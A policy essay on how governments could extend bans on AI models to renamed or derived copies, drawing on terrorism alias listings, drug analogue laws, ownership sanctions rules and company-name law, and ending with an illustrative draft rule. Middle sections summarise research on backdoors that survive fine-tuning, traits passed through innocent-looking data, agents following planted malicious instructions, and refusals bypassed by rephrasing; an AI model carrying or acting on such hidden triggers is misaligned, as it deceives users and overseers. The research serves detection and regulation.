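When ministers make an alias order, they rely on the danger they found when they listed the original group. A similar shortcut for AI models would be fair only if models made from dangerous ones were usually dangerous too. The House Committee on Homeland Security assumed this in its November 2026 report, which describes renamed products as "each carrying the original model's training and behavior". Experiments on altered models support that assumption for some kinds of danger and contradict it for others, so a regulator first needs to know why the government banned the original.

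### Four reasons for a ban

Governments have at least four reasons to restrict AI models. Each reason needs a different test of whether a second model is the same in substance.

| Reason for the ban | What has to match | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something dangerous, such as build a working cyberattack | What the second model can do | Tests of ability |
| The model has hidden or biased behaviour | Weights inherited from the original | Comparison of weights, and tests of behaviour |
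| Users' data reaches a foreign operator | Who runs the service | Hosting contracts and network traffic |
| Users pay a foreign developer or come to depend on it | The commercial tie | Licences, invoices and the source of updates |

A regulator can test directly for a dangerous capability, so a model's origin is only a clue to whether it has one. Hidden behaviour is harder to test for because the tester may not know what to look for. If the original model had a secret trigger, inherited weights are a good reason to suspect that a copy has it too, even if the copy passes every test.

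The result of the data test depends only on who runs the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, so Zhipu presumably never saw their questions. A company that does the same has to handle access controls and monitoring itself, as eWeek notes in *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. If Zhipu put an American model behind its own chatbot, users' data would still go to Zhipu, so a ban meant to prevent that should name the operator.

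A user's commercial tie to the developer also doesn't depend on how closely their model matches the original. A hobbyist who downloads Kimi K2.5 has an exact copy of Moonshot's model and may never deal with the company, while Cursor heavily altered the same model to make Composer 2 under a commercial arrangement. A free download can still lead to dependence. The House committee reports that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that already has the weights could keep running them, but it might have to pay for the next version or do without it.

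### How R1 1776 differs from R1

Perplexity's R1 1776, the uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1, matches R1 for some of these purposes but not others. In an example from eWeek, researchers asked both models how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no forecast, while R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included ways China might retaliate.

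Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, measured the difference on a larger scale. They collected questions about topics that are sensitive in China, discarded any that one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 refused or answered with a stock pro-China statement. R1 1776 did neither for any of these questions, while DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, did one or the other for about 13%.

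Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts about them. The company says in *R1 1776* that the new model performed on par with R1 in mathematics and reasoning. It had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the extra training had a narrow purpose.

The result for censorship is strong but covers only English. When Naseh and colleagues translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi, so a model's behaviour in one language does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. They did not report results for R1 1776 on the translated questions. Perplexity says its own test, with more than 1,000 examples, was multilingual.

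Removing the censorship also did not make the answers reliable. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer the same questions, then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge which model was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer 58% of the time. In one case, according to GPT-4.1, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a co-author of Charter 08, a Chinese democracy manifesto.

The table compares four products with R1 as DeepSeek offers it in its own app. Some entries are inferences.

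| Product | Capability | Political censorship | Data reaches DeepSeek? | Tie to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered R1 on a firm's own computers | Same | Same, apart from any filters in the app | No | Weak |
| R1 1776, run by Perplexity | About the same | None found in English | No | Weak |
| A Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, on a firm's own computers | Probably lower | Almost none found in English | No | Weak |
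| A new DeepSeek model trained from scratch, in DeepSeek's app | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Yes | Strong |

If the government had banned R1 to keep data away from DeepSeek, a rule based on lineage would misclassify three of these products. It would ban R1 1776 and the unaltered R1 on a firm's own computers, although neither sends DeepSeek any data, and it would miss the new model in the app. The entry about filters reflects a distinction in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), which describes R1's censorship as a "partly editable component" of what the model learned, to which the service adds further filters. A downloaded copy includes the censorship in the weights but not the service's filters.

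### Models from one base can have very different abilities

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how much a dangerous ability can change without a new base model. Zhipu says on its *GLM-5.3* page that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training a developer does after building the base. The table gives Zhipu's scores for both models and CAISI's scores for R1 and R1-0528, an update DeepSeek released under almost the same name.

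| Models | Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | CyberGym: finding security flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench: building attacks from known flaws | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| R1 and R1-0528 | Cybench: hacking challenges | 16.7 | 35.5 |
| R1 and R1-0528 | SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | 25.4 | 44.6 |
| R1 and R1-0528 | MMLU-Pro: general knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 |

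In both pairs, one score barely changed while another roughly doubled. A regulator who compared R1 and R1-0528 only on general knowledge would have thought them nearly identical and missed the change in their hacking ability.

Other evidence supports Zhipu's own numbers, which might overstate the new model's ability. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench using a different test set-up, about 3 points from Zhipu's result. That difference is far smaller than the 30-point gap between the models. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected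 cyber defenders because it could build complete attacks.

If a government had banned GLM-5.3 for this ability, a comparison of weights would link GLM-5.2 to it through their common base, even though GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high on ExploitBench. A government could also make the opposite mistake by testing GLM-5.2, finding the risk tolerable, and assuming the same of other models made from that base. Zhipu wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company increased post-training.

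A model unrelated to the banned one can also have the ability that worried the government. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. A ban on GLM-5.2 and its descendants would have left Kimi K3, the stronger model, available. Such a ban also loses value quickly as other models catch up. CAISI (2026) found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

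Distillation passes one model's abilities to another without copying any weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that Chinese developers shortened their development times by distilling American models. Even a little distillation can improve a model. When Naseh and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 1,000 examples from an existing distillation dataset, its score rose from 77.0% to 84.6% on a set of mathematics problems and from 33.8% to 41.9% on graduate-level science questions. Its score on a harder mathematics competition did not change.

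A seller might instead claim to have removed the dangerous ability from a descendant. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a refusal is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. Refusals also depend on how a request looks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but did not refuse to continue any of ten tasks that involved building attacks. To support the claim, the seller would have to show that the altered model fails even when capable testers try to make it succeed.

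### Hidden behaviour can survive further training

A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, and then do something harmful. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later training removes this behaviour. The researchers implanted it in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using triggers that included place names such as Reykjavik and harmful actions that included transferring money and deleting a file. The model nearly always performed the action when the trigger was present, and never did so otherwise.

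Huang and colleagues then trained the model to have a second hidden behaviour with a trigger they knew, hoping it would displace the first. Across 115 experiments, the extra training erased about 56% of the original behaviours. In 15 experiments the original survived intact, and in others it survived in part or its trigger now set off the second behaviour. When the researchers trained the model to drop the second behaviour, almost all the remaining original behaviours disappeared too. The model's internal activity still showed signs of recognising the old trigger, even though the trigger no longer set off the behaviour.

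That procedure was meant to clean the model. Most companies fine-tune a model just to make it do a job, and this seems less effective at removing hidden behaviour. In *MetaBackdoor*, a 2026 study, researchers implanted a hidden behaviour and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The behaviour still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that had never been compromised, so a customer who checked only the quality of its work would have noticed nothing. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers trained compromised models on clean data, using sets of roughly 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples for one task, and reported that the hidden behaviour persisted.

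These studies show that a derivative can inherit a hidden behaviour, which justifies suspicion if a regulator has found one in the original. They do not show that any widely used Chinese model contains one. They also used far less training than Cursor applied to Kimi K2.5, so they are weak evidence of how much of a hidden behaviour would survive in a product like Composer 2.

Regulators can measure visible faults more easily. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. If faults like these were the reason for a ban, a regulator could run the same tests on a derivative and compare the results. It would need to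 test in several languages, because in CAISI's tests of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

### Traits can pass through innocent-looking data

Inherited weights are not the only route for hidden behaviour. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

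1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves a particular animal.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. Fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

When the animal was a wolf, the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in one version of the test. The teacher's preference seems to affect which numbers it picks. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that contained each number about as often as the originals did. In three versions of Pythia, a small model, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect.

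The transfer depends heavily on whether teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a student can learn a preference from the small changes that preference causes in the teacher's output only if both models have the same internal links between the preference and those changes. A student with different links would learn something else. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers tried to pass a love of cats, dogs or tigers between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, and found no transfer in either direction.

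Tang and colleagues found that a teacher model's preference for an animal can transfer to a student that doesn't share its base. They counted a transfer only when the student favoured the animal more than every comparable student whose teacher had no preference. With Pythia as both teacher and student, transfer occurred in 97% of runs, and in those runs the student's preference typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, transfer occurred in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Transfer between unrelated models may be stronger with richer data than lists of numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work that achieved such transfer using questions on a broad range of subjects.

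*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have passed on hidden triggers in the same way, and these would be a stronger reason to ban a model than a liking for wolves. The effect may be fragile, however. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it mostly disappeared when they changed the standard instructions before each question, and it disappeared completely when they retrained all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did get a transfer after retraining all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

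This matters for a ban on hidden behaviour because a company could use a compromised version of Qwen to write training data for a clean version. Comparing their weights would link both to Qwen but would not show that one had been trained on the other's output. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of a distilled model if it shares a base with its teacher.

Using a different base model does not stop unwanted behaviour from carrying over when the training data openly contains it. DeepSeek trained six models, built on Qwen and Llama, on about 800,000 examples from R1. These models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, probably because DeepSeek's examples included few censored answers. But when Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to their 1,000 examples, the resulting model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, with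 little effect on its scores in mathematics and science.

That model also began to censor other subjects more often, although all the added answers concerned Taiwan. Nief and colleagues cite a more worrying result from Betley and others that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned (behaving in ways its developers did not intend) across many subjects. A derivative can therefore have faults that its parent never had, and an old finding about the parent would not cover them.

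### How much should lineage decide?

If a ban automatically covered every model made from the banned one, a ban on R1 for political censorship would also cover R1 1776, a version made specifically to remove that censorship. This would repeat the UK's mistake with Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, which stayed listed as an alias of Al-Qa'ida for years after it had fought Al-Qa'ida's supporters.

Descent from a banned model could instead only trigger an evaluation, and the new model would stay lawful until it failed. That would be fairer to people who alter models, but too slow for routine copies. CAISI published its findings on Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, and those on Kimi K2 Thinking about five weeks after. Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 alone. Testing each one would take a lot of work, mostly to confirm that it can do roughly what the original can, and people could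 keep downloading the copies in the meantime.

A presumption that the seller can rebut is the best of the three options when the ban concerns what a model can do or how it behaves. The regulator would have to prove that the new model was made from the banned one, and the ban would then apply unless the seller showed that the danger was gone. This puts a burden on small developers who can't afford serious testing, so the regulator should be willing to run the tests that justified the original ban. The presumption would also be harder to defend in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything, than in a decision about whether a company may sell a product.

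The evidence a seller needs to rebut the presumption that a derived model carries the same danger should depend on the type of danger. For political bias, good results on the original tests in several languages might be enough. For a dangerous ability, the seller would need to show that skilled testers had tried to bring it out and failed. For a hidden trigger, passing tests proves very little, so the presumption should be close to conclusive unless the seller can show that the specific behaviour is gone. When the ban is about data or money, descent should create no presumption, because contracts and server records provide direct evidence.

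The presumption should also apply only to models made from the banned one. If a government banned GLM-5.3 for its ability to build cyberattacks, a fine-tuned copy would be covered from the start, while the earlier GLM-5.2 would stay lawful unless it failed a test of its own.

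## How do other laws catch near-copies of what they ban?

Lawmakers faced near-copies long before AI models existed. Banned groups set up fronts, and drug makers alter a molecule so that it no longer matches the banned one. Sanctioned companies move their business into subsidiaries, and the directors of a failed firm may reopen under almost the same name. Under section 3(6) of the Terrorism Act, ministers decide whether two groups are the same. Other laws use tests based on control, chemistry, ownership or the name itself, and some of those tests suit AI models better.

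### Fronts for terrorist groups in the United States

A US law of 1996 lets the Secretary of State list foreign terrorist organisations. Listing allows the government to freeze a group's money and makes it a crime to knowingly support the group. At first the law did not mention aliases, but in 1999 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright listed the National Council of Resistance of Iran as another name for the People's Mujahedin, the Iranian group that Britain later removed from its own list.

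The council objected that the law gave the Secretary of State no power to list it as an alias, and that she had never found the council itself to be engaged in terrorism. Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Sentelle (2001) rejected both arguments in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*. He reasoned that a power to list a group implied a power to list it under another name, because otherwise the group could undo the listing by renaming itself. If the council was the People's Mujahedin, and the People's Mujahedin was a terrorist organisation, then so was the council. British alias orders depend on the same reasoning.

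The council did win on procedure. It had an office in Washington's National Press Building, and the court held that the Constitution entitled it to due process. The State Department had to let it respond to the unclassified evidence, submit evidence of its own and be heard, but the listing stayed in force in the meantime. British ministers don't have to offer a group anything similar before banning it.

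When the case came back, the State Department accepted that the two groups were not "one and the same". The council thought this should end the case, but Roberts (2004), in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*, a second judgment under the same name, disagreed. John Roberts, now Chief Justice of the United States, held that an organisation is also another's alias if the other "so dominates and controls" it that it is no longer meaningfully independent. He took this from the law of agency, under which a parent company that controls a subsidiary closely enough can be liable for what the subsidiary does. Without such a rule, he reasoned, a listed group could keep collecting money through a separately incorporated fundraising company.

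The evidence of control was strong. In December 2001 the FBI searched a house in Falls Church, Virginia, that both groups apparently used as an office. Agents found the two groups' papers mixed together, including bank records and signed blank cheques. Both groups' letterhead gave the same address in France, and a chart described the council as "The Political Branch" of the Iranian resistance. Massoud Rajavi led both organisations. Financial records therefore mattered more here than in the British cases.

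But the judges decided only whether the Secretary had enough information to reach that conclusion, not whether the FBI was right, so the case is a poor guide to what would persuade a jury.

Congress wrote an alias power into the law five months later. According to *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality*, a copy of the statute published by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Secretary can amend a listing if a group has changed its name, adopted a new alias, re-formed under another name or merged. The amendment takes effect on publication. The group has 30 days to challenge it in court, and a defendant can't dispute its validity at a criminal trial. The Secretary must also review every listing at least every five years, which British ministers don't have to do.

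The control test can cover bodies that few people would call the same as the listed group. A notice in the Federal Register (2019) added two media outlets, Amaq News Agency and Al Hayat Media Center, as aliases of Islamic State, an armed group that has governed cities. The US power also allows more precision than the British entry for the IRA. The United States listed the Real IRA by name in 2001, and the same notice named the 32 County Sovereignty Committee as an alias, according to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *32 County Sovereignty Committee v. Department of State*.

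For AI, a control test would work on companies but not on weights. It would cover a shell company that DeepSeek set up to sell its own model, but not R1 1776, which Perplexity made without DeepSeek's involvement. The US bill on government devices would miss R1 1776 too. Sentelle's reasoning holds for exact copies, but not along a chain of models that each differ a little from the last.

### Drugs that differ by a few atoms

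Drug law has the closest thing to a technical test of sameness. The US Analogue Act of 1986 covers substances that resemble a banned drug but are not on the list. In *McFadden v United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces, the government accepted that it had to prove two things about such a substance:

- Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest categories.
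- Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to that drug's or greater, or the seller claims or intends that it will be.

If the seller also intends people to consume it, federal law treats it as a drug in the strictest category.

Stephen McFadden supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with white powders known as "bath salts". He sold them under names such as "Speed", "No Speed" and "The New Up", and compared them to cocaine. Some labels said "not for human consumption", or that the product contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. Both statements echo the Analogue Act, which suggests that he or his supplier had read it. The trial judge told the jury that McFadden need only have known that he was distributing a substance with an effect similar to a controlled drug's, for people to consume. The jury convicted him on nine counts.

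The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was and so knew the features that made it an analogue. In the second case he need not have heard of the Act. The court sent McFadden's case back for a lower court to decide whether the mistake had affected the verdict. Roberts, by then Chief Justice, would have required more. He doubted that knowing a drug's identity proves much when the drug is obscure, and challenged readers to say which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled drug. (It is hydrocodone.)

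McFadden also argued that the Act was too vague. The court answered that the knowledge requirement reduces this problem, because it protects people who sell something without realising what it is. But the requirement doesn't help a chemist who wants to know in advance whether a new molecule is "substantially similar" to an old one, since the Act gives no measure of similarity.

Britain has dealt with this by defining whole chemical families in advance. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bans many drugs by name, but some entries describe a core molecule and the changes to it that the ban also covers. In April 2010 Parliament banned mephedrone, a popular stimulant, and a family of related compounds called cathinones. All three substances the Supreme Court names in McFadden's case fall within that family. A British prosecutor would have needed a laboratory to identify the molecule but would not have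 had to argue about its effects.

Sellers look for drugs that fall just outside a family definition. The cathinone definition required a particular ring of six carbon atoms. Naphyrone has a larger double ring in its place, so the ban did not cover it, and dealers were soon selling it as a legal replacement for mephedrone. The government banned naphyrone and related drugs that July, three months after the first ban. The American wording might well have covered naphyrone from the start, if a jury agreed that the structures were similar enough.

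Structure and effect correspond fairly well to a model's weights and behaviour. Suppose a government banned GLM-5.3 for its ability to build cyberattacks and used the American test to identify near-copies. A compressed copy would meet both parts of the test. GLM-5.2, which is related but much weaker at building them, would probably be outside the ban, though a seller could not be certain. Kimi K3 would be outside it however good it was at hacking, because its weights are unrelated. If the government instead banned R1 for political censorship, R1 1776 would not meet the second part and would remain lawful.

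The words "or greater" would be worth copying, because a derivative can be more dangerous than its parent. The clause on what a seller claims is also useful, because a shadow API advertised as a banned model could meet the second part through that advertising. The government would still have to prove a link between the weights, so a seller who lied and supplied a harmless model would not be guilty of supplying the banned one.

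Near-copies of models are in one respect easier to identify than near-copies of drugs, because closely matching weights point to a common origin, whereas two laboratories can make the same molecule independently. A British-style definition could therefore ban a named model and anything made from its weights through further training, merging, pruning or compression. California's vetoed bill defined derivatives in roughly this way. Distilled models would fall outside such a definition, as naphyrone fell outside the first ban.

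A rule like the one in McFadden's case would also protect customers. Cursor's engineers knew that they had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, so they would have known the relevant facts even if they had never heard of a ban. Most programmers who used Composer 2 on its first morning knew nothing about its origin, so they would have committed no crime.

### Companies that sanctioned people own

When the US Treasury sanctions someone, Americans must freeze that person's property and stop doing business with them. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) applies the same rules to any company at least 50% owned by sanctioned people, even if the company isn't on a sanctions list. Their shares count together, so a company is blocked if one sanctioned person owns 30% and another owns 25%.

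Indirect ownership counts too. If a sanctioned man owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then A is blocked, and B is blocked because A owns half of it, even though the man's stake in B is only a quarter. In a chain of four such companies, the fourth would still be blocked, although his stake in it would be about 6%.

The Treasury's test is clear but easy to get around. Under its guidance, the rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control", as King & Spalding's *Recent OFAC and DOJ Activity Signals Potential New Era* notes. After the United States sanctioned the Russian billionaire Viktor Vekselberg, past and current managers of his group took over shares in several of his companies, according to Kharon's *Divestments of Companies Owned by Sanctioned Russian Billionaire*. Even if he still controlled those companies, the 50% rule alone would not have covered them.

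OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes similar schemes. Vladimir Potanin, another Russian billionaire, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations, each benefiting one of his young children. A company sanctioned for drug trafficking re-formed under a new name, with new owners on paper, and carried on as before. Under the guidance, a transfer that only hides the old owner's interest does not end that interest. Warning signs include a transfer to relatives, a price that makes no commercial sense, or a date close to the sanctions, but none is decisive. Lawyers at Davis Polk think this approach erodes the "bright line" that made the 50% rule easy to follow.

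Penalties can be large. In June 2025 the US Treasury fined GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, about $216 million, mainly for managing a sanctioned Russian's investment through his nephew. The firm knew who the real investor was.

The US Commerce Department has had more trouble adopting such a rule. Its Entity List restricts exports to companies such as Zhipu, but traditionally did not cover a legally separate foreign subsidiary unless Commerce listed the subsidiary as well. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, complained in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that this encouraged listed companies to set up new companies, which it then had to find and list. British ministers have had much the same problem with Al-Muhajiroun's names.

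Commerce therefore extended the restrictions in September 2025 to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers, and could be liable even for an honest mistake. The department acknowledged that its public screening list would no longer be complete. If an exporter knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but could not work out how much, it had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption before shipping.

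The rule was in force for six weeks before Commerce suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a legally separate company in Singapore wholly owned by Zhipu could buy restricted American goods without an Entity List licence, as long as Commerce had not listed the company itself and the goods were not meant for Zhipu.

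A percentage rule suits company ownership better than merged models. Half of a company's shares usually bring half of the votes and profits, but a parent model's share of the weights is a poor guide to which abilities the merged model has. Monarch-7B, for example, has three parents, which contributed 36%, 34% and 30%. Under a 50% rule, a ban on only the first parent would not cover Monarch-7B, but a ban on the first two would, because their combined share is 70%. Anyone making a merge could also avoid the ban by keeping the banned models' share at 49%.

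The duty to investigate would work better for AI models than the percentage would. The law could require a cloud company that saw signs of a banned model in a customer's product to find out which model the product was built from before hosting it. This would put the work on businesses that can demand records from their suppliers. If an honest mistake were no defence, as under the Commerce rule, the duty would be harsh on small firms.

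### Reusing a failed company's name

British company law has a rule aimed at directors who let a company fail, leave its debts behind and carry on through a new company with almost the same name, known as a phoenix company. LexisNexis' *Prohibited names* explains the concern that creditors may think they are still dealing with the old company.

Section 216 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* applies to anyone who was a director in the 12 months before a company went into insolvent liquidation. For five years, that person may not direct or help to run a business under any name the company used in those 12 months, or under a name "so similar" that it suggests an association. The rule covers both registered and trading names, as The Gazette's *Reusing a company name after liquidation* points out. A court can give permission, and regulations allow some exceptions. Anyone who breaks the rule can go to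 prison and may have to pay the new company's debts personally. Creditman's *Re-use of prohibited company name* notes that courts have no discretion to reduce that liability.

In *Ricketts v Ad Valorem Factors* (2003), the Court of Appeal held a director personally liable for a debt of Air Equipment Company because he had also been a director of The Air Component Company, which had failed. The names shared one distinctive word. The judges considered them in context, including what the companies sold and who their customers were, and concluded that people would probably connect the two companies. The law did not require proof that the second company was the first under a new name.

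Section 216 does not cover a director who gives the new company an unrelated name, even if it has the same staff, premises and customers. A similar rule for models would restrict an update like R1-0528, which kept most of R1's name, but a seller could avoid it by choosing an unrelated name. The rule might still be useful against sellers who want to profit from a banned model's reputation, because they need customers to recognise the model.

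Section 216 is more useful as a precedent in that it restricts people instead of companies. A similar rule for AI could require anyone who had sold a banned model to get permission before releasing another within a fixed period. The regulator would not have to prove that the two models were related, because the earlier sale would trigger the duty. The rule would not affect other people who had downloaded the weights, so it would work best for hosted models.

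### How the designs rank

The table ranks these laws from 1 (best) to 5, counting the American and British approaches to drugs separately. The rankings are judgments about how each law works in its own field.

| Design | Notice to the public | Ease of proof | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alias listing | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| US drug analogue rule | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| UK drug family definitions | 3 | 2 | 2 |
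| 50% ownership rules | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Section 216 on company names | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Alias listing gives the best notice because anyone can look up a name. Section 216 comes next, since directors know their old company's name and the only uncertainty is how similar a new name can be. A chemist can apply a family definition, but an ordinary buyer can't. The ownership rule is easy to state, but the facts it depends on may be in a foreign company register or a private trust. Under the analogue rule, even an expert may not know whether a substance is covered until a jury decides.

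Proving a breach of section 216 takes little more than company records and a comparison of names, while a family definition needs a laboratory result. In the council's case, the alias listing took a long FBI investigation, but prosecutors could then rely on it without proving the link again. Ownership is simple to prove from an honest register but very hard to prove when relatives hold the shares. The analogue rule is the hardest to prove because prosecutors have to show the substance's structure, its effect and what the defendant knew.

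Ranked by how hard they are to evade, the laws fall in nearly the reverse order. A drug maker can't design a molecule to fall just outside the analogue rule, because nobody knows exactly where its limit is. A family definition covers thousands of compounds nobody has made yet, but its limits are clear enough to design around, as naphyrone showed. The ownership rule automatically covers a new subsidiary, but not a company that a relative holds for the owner. An alias listing, like a British alias order, doesn't cover the next name until officials find it, and a director can avoid section 216 by choosing a dissimilar name.

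Family definitions are the only design that ranks in the top three on every measure. This would also be true for open-weight models, because a regulator can download the weights and test them, much as a laboratory tests a powder. For a hosted model, the regulator would first have to obtain the weights.

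## What would an alias rule for AI models say, and how would it decide hard cases?

The alias power takes up fewer than 300 words of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, in section 3(6) to (9), and much of it could apply to AI models with modest changes. The draft below is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. It assumes that a government keeps a public register of banned models and has banned a model for what it can do or how it behaves. If the worry is about users' data or payments to a foreign company, the government should name the operator or the developer instead.

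### An illustrative rule

1. The regulator may order that an unregistered name counts as another name for a banned model if it finds that (a) someone is supplying the banned model, wholly or partly, under that name, or (b) the model supplied under that name derives from the banned model.
2. A model derives from another if someone made its weights from the other model's weights by copying, further training, merging, pruning or compression, in any number of steps. Training a model only on another model's answers does not count.
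3. The regulator may not make an order on ground (b), and must revoke one it has made, if a supplier shows that the new model lacks the danger for which the government banned the original.
4. While the order is in force and the original remains on the register, the law applies to the model identified in the order as if the register listed it under the new name. It does not apply to other models with that name.
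5. The regulator may revoke an order at any time. An order lapses after two years unless the regulator renews it.
6. A court may find without an order that a model derives from a banned one, but may punish only people who knew that it did. A defendant may rely on clause 3.
7. The regulator may permit a named company to run a banned model on its own servers, subject to conditions.

### What carries over and what has to change

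Clause 1 keeps the two grounds in section 3(6), including the words "wholly or partly", which matter because a seller could send some questions to the banned model and the rest to a lawful one. Section 3(6) requires only that the minister believe a ground is met, but clause 1 requires a finding, because other laboratories can check whether one set of weights came from another.

The draft rule omits the Act's phrase "for all practical purposes the same". Ministers need a loose phrase for groups because no single fact makes two groups the same. Whether one model descends from another is a single fact, but descent doesn't prove that the danger survived, as Perplexity's uncensored version of R1 shows. The draft therefore requires the regulator to prove descent, then lets the supplier try to prove that the danger has gone.

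The register also has to be clear about what it bans. When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lawyers were unsure what it was controlling. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), controlling the models themselves, and not their weights or source code, would be a first for the department. A register could avoid this doubt by identifying the weights, with hashes where the files are public, and using the name only as a label.

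Clause 4 follows section 3(7) closely, including its limit to acts that occur while the order is in force. But the last sentence of clause 4 reverses the Act's same-name rule. That rule would be easy to abuse if applied to models, because someone could name a disguised copy of a banned model after a popular lawful one, and an order against the copy would then ban both.

Clause 6 adapts section 3(9), which lets a prosecutor prove sameness in court without an order. Someone who downloads a banned model and uploads it as "Sunflower 2" knows what it is, so the ban covers that person from the first day. The order matters mainly for everyone else, because it publishes a fact they could not have known. A cloud company may not know what Sunflower 2 is made from, but once the name is on the register, the company has no excuse for hosting the model.

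### Who would have to obey

A model has no members, so the duties have to fall on the people who supply, host or use it. Praising a banned model or publishing research on it should stay lawful.

Copies of a model also multiply without anyone directing them, since people can alter an open-weight model without contacting its developer or each other. In June 2026 Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to an article on the legal website Lawfare. Just Security, a journal of national security law, describes fine-tuning communities and developer networks on every continent. Prosecuting one uploader would not stop the others, so the duties have to fall mainly on businesses that many copies pass through.

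| Who | Duty | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who alters a banned model | Not to supply or host the result | At once, if they know what they started from |
| A public model library | To remove the files and block new uploads of them | When the regulator publishes a hash or makes an order |
| A cloud company | To stop running the model for customers, and to ask about a model's origin when there are warning signs | When the regulator makes an order, or at once if the company knows what the model is |
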